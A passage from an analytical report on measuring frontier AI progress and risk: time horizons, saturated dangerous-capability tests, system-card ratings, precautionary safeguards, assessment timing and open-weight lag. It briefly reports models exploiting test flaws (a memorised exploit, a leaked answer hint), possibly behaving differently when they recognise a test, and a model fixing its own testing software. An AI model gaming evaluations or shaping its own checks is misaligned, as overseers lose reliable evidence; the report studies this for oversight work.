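|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The result for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, so the arithmetic holds up. The table also fits Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than one would expect from METR's chart. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is faster than METR's old trend and not far behind its new one. Whether progress inside OpenAI looks slow or fast therefore depends on the required success rate.

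The 80% horizon is also the less certain of the two, because it is far shorter than the tasks in the data. If the agents had finished 48% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have doubled since March, to about 26 minutes.

### Is the gap really thirtyfold?

The 6.6 hours is Naam's conversion of a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, not a measurement by METR. The conversion assumes that the horizon grows tenfold for every 14 points, so an error of three points would change it by a factor of about 1.6. ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in METR's human times could add a factor of 2.3. Even if both errors were in the same direction, together they would account for less than a fourfold gap.

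Tasks that no agent could finish alone could explain much more, and Naam's article lists them among the objections it answers. An agent may need a colleague's approval, for example, or a file it can't open. Suppose this is true of 15% of a company's tasks, whatever their length. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If the odds of success change at the same rate as in the earlier example (*b* = 0.6), this makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long but shortens the 50% horizon by only a third. Allowing for such tasks would reduce a 33-fold gap to about sevenfold.

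OpenAI's figures are at least consistent with this. Between March and October, success rates became less dependent on length, as they would if a growing share of the failures were ones that a better model could not fix. A measure of the model's capability should exclude those failures, but a company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should still count them.

Measuring the gap in minutes may also exaggerate it. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, a model with a 12-minute horizon is hardly weaker than one with a 30-minute horizon, and 6.6 hours is only 13 times as long as 30 minutes. The ratio also assumes that longer tasks are harder in both settings. METR's note mentions a counterexample, SWE-Lancer, which is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. A job's price should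 roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success.

At 50% success the gap is probably smaller. With the same *b*, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 33 hours, roughly 15 times the figure in the table. Some gap is still hard to deny, although its size and meaning are disputed. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, and METR warned about the difference between benchmarks and real work ten months before Naam's article.

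The evidence for Google is thinner. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, and says that humans remain involved even as AI automates some parts. This is consistent with a short horizon but doesn't establish that the horizon is 9 minutes. The two companies' figures also don't show what is happening at Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed. Naam used little of Anthropic's data because the company publishes less of it.

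An agent with a low success rate can still be useful. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. At 46% success, handing the task over saves about an hour on average, even though the researcher still has to do more than half of the tasks. This may be why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports spending of up to $23,000 a day, while OpenAI maintains that humans are still central to AI development.

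### Paid freelance projects

The strongest evidence that models are quickly getting better at real work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and people judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. Many of the projects call for design, animation or other work that a program can't grade, so the index avoids one of the main weaknesses of METR's tasks.

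The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, the standard error of that score is about 3 points, so luck can't explain the rise. The test also seems to have room to measure further gains, since the best model still fails more than half of the projects.

The figure describes only one model, though. Anthropic's own table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a client who picked either would get acceptable work half as often. The table's results also don't fit well with ordinary rankings. GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, yet it fails on about four in five freelance projects.

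Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already decided what to order, written a brief and collected the files. An employee often has to work out what the problem is, and knows things about the company that nobody has written down. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore good evidence about work that a client could send to a stranger, but weaker evidence about the work OpenAI's researchers give their agents. Still, the agents' success rate on the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

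### Does the risk wait for adoption?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even real gains in ability change the world slowly. They distinguish three steps, each with its own pace: the invention of better AI methods, the building of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit much from electricity because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work around it.

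On this view, risk depends mainly on deployment, meaning where people use a model and how much they let it do. A model that passes a medical exam harms no patient until a hospital relies on it. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt technology slowly because their mistakes can do serious harm, and regulators often require this. Overseers would have years to watch a technology spread, however fast the scores rise. Low reliability on real tasks supports the argument, since few firms would give an important process to an agent that fails half the time.

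The main reply is that some misuse needs no wide adoption. A single group can use a model to attack computer networks or plan a biological weapon on the day it becomes available. Attackers can also tolerate failure much better than businesses can, so an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is a poor measure of the danger they pose. If an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into any one organisation, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 organisations has an 88% chance of getting into at least one.

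Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defence outside the model, in email filters and better-protected systems, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't detect whether it is for marketing or fraud. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses. For biological weapons, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. These barriers help, but they protect only those who have put them up, and an organisation that is slow to adopt AI may be equally slow to adopt defences against it.

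AI developers' own use of their models is a further exception. OpenAI's researchers can use a new model for work before the public has access to it, without having to persuade customers or rearrange buildings. Risks that arise inside the company, such as an agent having too much access to its systems, can therefore begin before the model is released.

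## What happens to a risk assessment when its tests are saturated?

Because some risks begin before release, developers try to find out early whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. They can't let it attack a real hospital, so they test it on an easier task, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A model that fails the easier task probably can't do the harmful one either, but passing leaves the harm possible without showing that the model could cause it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the knowledge in the company's multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm.

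Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous in a particular way. A dangerous model would pass the easier test 95% of the time, and a harmless one 30% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.8%. If it passes, the chance rises to 26%, which is worrying but far from proof. Now suppose that models improve until harmless ones also pass 95% of the time. The chance then stays at 10% whatever the result, so assessors have lost the evidence of safety that was easiest to get, even though nothing has shown that the model is dangerous.

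Even before a test is saturated, a model's failure is reassuring only if the testers elicited its best work. On one test of AI research skills, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the usual kind. Refusals can also hide ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question biology test with a pass mark of 80%, based on experts' answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions, and counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. Anyone relying on the raw score alone would have ruled out an ability that the model may well have.

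The harm also has to depend on the skill being tested. On another of OpenAI's four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 45%, below the pass mark of 54%, even with refusals counted as correct. If the harm required that skill, this one failure would have ruled it out. OpenAI still rated the model High for biology because it had passed the other three tests. The company evidently treats these tests as rough indicators rather than as steps that every dangerous model must be able to complete.

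### Saturated tests in developers' reports

A system card is a developer's report on the testing and safety of a new model. OpenAI's cards use two main levels for dangerous abilities, High and, above it, Critical. The table includes results from these cards and from Google DeepMind's report. The July results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Area | Test results | Decision |
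|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | 11 of 12 older hard challenges, 0 of 13 newer ones | Below the capability threshold, but safeguards stay |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | about 100% on Cybench, 66% on CyberGym | No formal threshold; harder tests and more monitoring |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | Roughly reached the scores that had allowed a simple rule-out | Below the threshold, mainly on staff judgement |
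| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 96.7% on hacking challenges | High, below Critical |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Biology | Passed 3 of 4 tests, 2 of them possibly saturated | High as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cybersecurity | 100% on ExploitBench; two other tests retired as saturated | Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Biology | Passed 3 of 4 tests, 2 of them possibly saturated | High as a precaution |

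Google DeepMind's result shows why a developer needs a harder test ready before the old one saturates. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, so they could no longer rule out much. It solved none of the 13 newer ones, which gave some reassurance, but its true success rate on challenges of that kind could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

For its Cybench result, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would score about 96%. This is a sensible rule for ruling out danger, since an attacker can also try again, but it makes scores reach the ceiling sooner. Anthropic described all its cybersecurity tests as saturated, although the score on CyberGym was 66%, well short of saturation by the usual definition. Its staff had also seen signs of abilities that the tests didn't capture, including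 some they hadn't expected until later.

OpenAI also uses "saturated" loosely. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 48% on one of the two biology tests that OpenAI calls "possibly saturated". OpenAI suspects saturation because the previous model scored slightly higher, a difference that could be noise. Unless the test's highest achievable score is far below 100%, this looks more like stagnation, and a better model might still score higher.

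### Harder tasks

Evaluators can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but the new test may also become saturated. OpenAI replaced its original hacking challenges with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, saturated the new set in July, and OpenAI had retired those challenges by September.

Public tests can also be contaminated. On one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the software flaw it was given, so it used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version with flaws made public after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memorization doesn't explain its whole lead.

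For the Critical rating, OpenAI relied partly on a much more realistic test. Its experts gave GPT-6 Astra widely used, well-protected software and supervised it for safety, but didn't give it ideas or direct its research. The model developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. An attack on the core of an operating system took up to 12 hours.

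With successes like these, assessors don't have to infer a model's ability from an easier task. A failure in the same kind of test is harder to interpret, because another tester might have succeeded. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw GPT-6 Astra break into a good deal of real software but not into any fully hardened target. Irregular's results alone would have been much weaker grounds for a Critical rating.

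Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also rose between OpenAI's two cards, from 19 of 197 challenges solved (about 10%) in July to 34 of 226 (about 15%) in September. The different set of challenges may explain the rise, but anyone who had treated the July figure as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it.

OpenAI has introduced three biology tests based on unpublished laboratory results, which a model can't have memorised. GPT-6 Astra scored below the pass mark on all three and on a similar older test. These results are the card's main evidence against a Critical rating for biology. But OpenAI acknowledges that the new tests' pass marks were hard to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody knows what score would correspond to a real ability to cause harm, so scoring below the mark is weaker evidence than it looks.

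These tests are expensive to replace, because someone has to do the laboratory work first and keep the results private. They can also contain mistakes. In an older biology test, the name of a software setting revealed how many options were right, and some versions of the model detected this. OpenAI retired another test because its answers came from a computer program's predictions, so a model could score well by copying the program's errors.

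Time pressure makes mistakes in a risk assessment more likely. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix problems in the software that was testing it, which would be risky if the model had harmful goals of its own. The company found no evidence of such goals and didn't consider the risk significant, but it warned that staff in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand.

### Trials with people

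A controlled trial comes closer to showing whether people can do more harm with the model than without it. In an expert trial on biology, participants got slightly less help from Claude Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor, and the model still made errors that would have caused the work to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the next capability threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

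Trials in a real laboratory are more convincing still, since much laboratory skill is hard to learn from text, but they are slow. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it had early results from an outside trial that compared novices using AI models with novices using only the internet, but the trial had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the older model had clearly helped the novices, its successor probably would too. It would be much less useful to learn that the older model hadn't helped, because the newer one might have gained the missing skill.

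Trials can also become harder to run as models improve. METR had studied whether AI speeds up software developers by comparing their work with and without it. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls this method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save them time. Others used several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret. The raw data probably understate the speed-up, since the tasks on which AI helps most are missing from the trial.

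### Asking the staff

Anthropic's threshold for AI research was whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. After Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests, the company asked 16 employees whether the model could do this. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could, even with near-term improvements to its supporting software.

A survey is quick and cheap, and the 16 Anthropic employees surveyed knew both the job and the model. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's February report, found serious weaknesses in the survey. The lowest answer available on the main question was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring.

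Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more doubtful on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it pointed out that contacting only those with worrying answers can bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help decide whether to rule the danger out.

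METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR's own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of any credible report, after months of people using the model, that it had automated an important field of research.

Anthropic has since put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This is a reasonable response to tests that no longer give a clear answer. But an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a threshold, because it depends on how the company weighs evidence that it may not publish.

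Outside experts can provide some of that checking. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a later OpenAI model and finished its final report 18 days after first getting access, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in one layer of protection, and a test of biological knowledge would not have found it.

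### Records of real use

Evidence from months of public use helped METR reach its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model. Such evidence also depends on people noticing and reporting what happens. A lack of reports is fairly good evidence that a model hasn't transformed a field of science, because that would be hard to hide, but it is much weaker evidence that no criminal has used the model.

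Developers can get some of this information earlier by reusing old conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a sample of users' conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write the last reply in each, and estimated how often the replies would break OpenAI's rules. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. Real conversations have an advantage over invented ones because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

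The method works best for common problems. OpenAI ran a similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 tasks, its true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, which would mean many failures a day in a popular product. Ordinary conversations also show little about what a determined attacker could achieve, because few users are trying to cause serious harm.

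### What general benchmarks can still do

These methods are all slow or uncertain, but a general score such as MMLU or the ECI is a poor substitute because dangerous abilities don't all rise together. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor across a set of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful to experts in the trial. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's hacking challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models scored almost the same on one test of biological design (0.528 and 0.529).

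OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, which covers helping to build better AI. These three ratings could not all have come from a single number. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together. They had the same ratings in cybersecurity and biology, but only GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

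General benchmarks can still serve as a first filter. Google DeepMind runs automated tests of reasoning, coding and other skills during development, and uses the results to judge whether a new version needs another round of risk tests. If a model is far ahead of any its developer has assessed, findings about what earlier models couldn't do are no longer a safe guide.

A small difference between models can also save work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Claude Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A developer in that position can reuse much of its assessment of the stronger model, provided that assessment was sound. Reusing it is risky for a model with extra training in one field, such as biology, because a large gain there might hardly change the model's average score.

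### Safeguards when nobody knows

If the evidence can't rule out a danger, a developer can add safeguards as if the danger were real. Anthropic did this in 2025 for the risk that Claude Opus 4 would help with biological weapons, according to its *System card* (2025). Google DeepMind has a formal category for models that it "cannot rule out" as having reached a capability threshold, and it adds safeguards to those models.

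The case for this approach is that waiting for certainty can leave a dangerous model poorly protected. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It tightened security at once and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, it confirmed the rating. If it had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent those weeks using a Critical model under the old controls.

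Other alarms turn out to be false. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's threshold for biological and other weapons, but later analysis showed that it hadn't. The main objection to precaution is that it restricts such models and burdens their users. OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones, and acknowledged that they could hinder harmless users. For example, a security worker looking for flaws in their own company's software may send much the same requests as an attacker.

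Whether safeguards are worth the burden depends on both the probability and the size of the possible harm. If there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, safeguards that would prevent $1 billion of harm from a dangerous model are worth up to $100 million. Saturated tests strengthen the objection, because they can no longer rule out that 10% chance for a growing number of models, including many harmless ones. GPT-5.6 was the first model family in which OpenAI rated even the smaller, cheaper models High.

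A precautionary rating can also become permanent. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology in 2025, and its main models still had that rating in November 2026. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both mention that further laboratory trials might change the conclusion. But a company that has already paid for the safeguards has less reason to pay for a trial, especially if the model will be out of date by the time the results arrive.

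Developers can reduce the burden by limiting who faces the restrictions. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI lets approved security workers apply for models with fewer restrictions, and other users can send a blocked request to a less capable model. This approach doesn't work for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their safeguards. For these, precaution means delaying or cancelling the release, so a false alarm has far more serious consequences.

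## How often and how early must a model be assessed?

How often overseers need to assess models depends on the pace of progress. In the table, the older pace is METR's estimate that time horizons double every seven months, and the newer one is Kinniment and colleagues' current estimate of 3.6 months. The last column uses Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year.

| Time since the last assessment | Growth in time horizon, older pace | Growth in time horizon, newer pace | Gain in ECI points |
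|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 7 |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold | 14 |

At the newer pace, if the best model has a three-hour horizon at one yearly check, the best model at the next will have a 30-hour horizon.

### When to start preparing

Frequent assessments aren't enough, because assessing a model and adding safeguards both take time. Suppose a developer needs stronger safeguards before its best model reaches 170 on the ECI. It starts a one-month assessment every three months, and the safeguards then take two more months to install.

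After each result, the developer can start work on the safeguards or wait for the next assessment. If it waits, that assessment starts three months after the last one did, the result arrives a month later, and the safeguards are ready two months after that. The models will by then have improved for six months since the first measurement. The developer can therefore wait only if the threshold is more than six months of progress away, with some allowance for error. It should start preparing if

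distance to threshold ≤ yearly rate × (interval + assessment time + installation time) + measurement error

with the times in years. At 14 points a year, six months of progress is 7 points. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the strongest models extend about 3 points either way, so a model may be 3 points better than its score suggests. Together these make 10 points, and preparation has to start once a model scores 160.

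If progress is twice as fast, the margin is 17 points and preparation has to start at 153. A developer that kept the 10-point margin might measure a score of 159 and wait. Its models would reach 170 in less than five months, more than a month before the safeguards were ready. Testing more often wouldn't fully solve this, because a 10-point margin would require the three periods to total three months, and assessment and installation already take that long.

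These numbers are only an illustration, and the rule assumes steady growth, whereas real scores rise in jumps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 (score 157.7) on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 (162.5) twelve days later. At the average rate, that gain would have taken four months. For a record-setting model released in early December 2026, Epoch AI's trend predicts a score of 168.8, with a 90% range from 165.2 to 175.0. A cautious developer could use the 6 points between the prediction and the top of that range as its error, which would raise the margin from 10 points to 13.

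Growth can also speed up before anyone notices. If progress had doubled in speed in June 2026, the best score would have taken about five months to rise above Epoch AI's range. By then a developer would have used up most of the six months in the example. Planning for double speed from the start avoids this, but if the pace stays at 14 points a year, a 17-point margin means starting almost 15 months before the threshold. The case for the larger margin is that, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

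The rule also needs a threshold that can be placed on the scale, and nobody knows at what ECI score a model could help build a biological weapon. The rule is easier to apply to a threshold for working without supervision, which can be stated as a time horizon. Horizons grow exponentially, so the margin is a factor by which to divide the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 hours and the whole cycle again takes six months. At the newer pace, horizons grow 3.2-fold in that time, and the true horizon may be about 2.2 times the measured one, as in METR's interval for GPT-5. Dividing 40 by both factors gives about five and a half hours. That is early, but METR can measure horizons of that length well, whereas in May 2026 it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

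### What companies promise

Developers' first safety policies tied new tests to "effective" computing power, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised new tests after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch improvements from further training and better tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later set their own testing intervals.

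| Policy | Increase in effective computing power that required new tests | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | Every 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | No fixed interval |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | Every 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4-fold | Every 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No fixed step | "Regularly" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed step | Before release and after significant changes |
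| Anthropic, February 2026 | No fixed step | Risk report every 3 to 6 months |

If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, it doubles in 3.6 months, quadruples in about seven and grows sixfold in about nine. Testing at steps like these, rather than after a fixed number of months, makes tests more frequent if computing power grows faster. But it doesn't account for improvements made after training, and effective computing power is hard to estimate. Google DeepMind's first policy also called for a "safety buffer", which is much like the margin in the rule. Tests would be designed to give a warning early enough to cover the gap until the next round.

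Anthropic lengthened the interval between scheduled assessments from three months to six as progress sped up. The best models used to gain 6 ECI points a year, or 1.5 per three-month interval. They now gain 14 a year, or 7 per six-month interval, which is more than four times as much. In practice, new releases prompt tests far more often than the schedule does. Epoch AI's list contains seven Anthropic models released between 5 February and 24 July 2026, or about one every four weeks.

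The policy has also changed quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, a research organisation, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI values the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

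Outside reviews can reduce that reliance, but they take time. Anthropic published its second risk report, which runs to 186 pages, on 14 August 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The section on automated research assessed models as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, yet it did not come out until 20 October. METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July, which is slightly longer than the roughly 110 days in which time horizons double at the newer pace.

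The previous review also lagged behind new models. METR (2026) published its assessment of the February report in May, when Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR notes in a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that neither the report nor the review applies to that model. The review was still useful for later reports because METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, long before it replaced every researcher.

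### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach the automated research threshold in Anthropic's current policy. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings as much as two did before. For this second route, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. The baseline takes account of the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI.

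In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes another line from that version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

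The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Cotra read METR's public assessment in November and concluded that the company had already crossed the threshold.

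Anthropic's position changed within weeks, as its filings for a stock-market listing show. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

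Anthropic had a good reason to act on expected progress. The interval around METR's public estimate of the speed-up began at 1.5, so waiting until the whole interval was above 2 might have taken several more models. The drawback is that outsiders can't check a private forecast as they could, at least in principle, check a measurement. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. An outside overseer therefore knows that Anthropic expects to pass the threshold but can't work out how much time is left.

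Anthropic's plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to watch for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models have harmful goals. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Gains without a new model

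*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examines ways to make an existing model more capable, such as giving it tools, writing better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. It estimates that achieving the same gain through training alone would have taken more than five times as much computation for most methods, and more than twenty times as much for some. Some methods did need extra training, but this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

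More recent models show the same effect. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 twenty-five days later. It made R1 by training the same base model further in reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. At 14 points a year, that 6.6-point difference equals almost six months of progress. An assessor who had tested only V3 would have badly underestimated what developers could do with it. Because V3 was open-weight, anyone with enough computing power could try something similar.

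That gain was unusually large because it came from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model, which can happen only once. DeepSeek's update to R1 four months later added only 2.3 points. But better supporting software can still improve newer models a lot. It more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance on a test of AI research. For most models, adding 2 or 3 points to the margin for such improvements seems reasonable. Developers of open-weight models have reason to add more, because they can't add safeguards after release.

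Safeguards can also be weaker than an assessor assumed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap the company discovered in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Regular assessments therefore need to cover the safeguards as well as the model.

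### Use inside the company

Tests just before release come too late for risks that begin when a developer's own staff start using a model, such as an agent misusing its access. For these risks, the deadline in the rule should be the first internal use. If staff use a model for two months before release, safeguards have to be ready two months earlier, which adds 2.3 points to the margin, or 4.7 if scores rise twice as fast. OpenAI's 2025 policy partly reflects this, because it requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, though only before release for models at the High level.

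Assessors can instead examine the models a company is using on a given date, whether or not it plans a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the results of its pilot of this approach, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. This approach can catch models that a company uses for months and never sells, which a test before release would miss. It also covers several companies over the same period, so reviewers can compare them directly. But the findings from a one-month window soon go out of date, so assessors would have to repeat the exercise regularly.

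### How far behind are open-weight models?

If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can restrict access to it, but that only helps until someone releases an open-weight model with the same ability. The time between the two releases limits how long everyone else has to prepare.

Epoch AI's data give a rough estimate of the lag between closed and open-weight models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is open-weight (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*) and has an ECI score of 157.3. The first closed model to score at least that much was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March with a score of 158.6, so the lag was about 4.4 months. Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which gives a lag of about seven months at the lower score and just under three at the upper one.

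The lag also depends on when one measures it. The day before Kimi K3 came out, no open-weight model scored above about 152, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost eight months earlier.

Moonshot's own results suggest a much shorter lag. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released a week earlier, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. But GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.7 points ahead on the ECI.

Other estimates range from three to seven months:

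| Ability | Estimate published | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General (ECI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, UK government institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Cyber ECI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The UK figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the last two come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The four-month estimate is probably too short for planning. Epoch AI also gives an average gap of 8 points for the same period, which is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two averages can differ because scores rise in jumps, but a range of four to seven months fits the evidence better than either figure.

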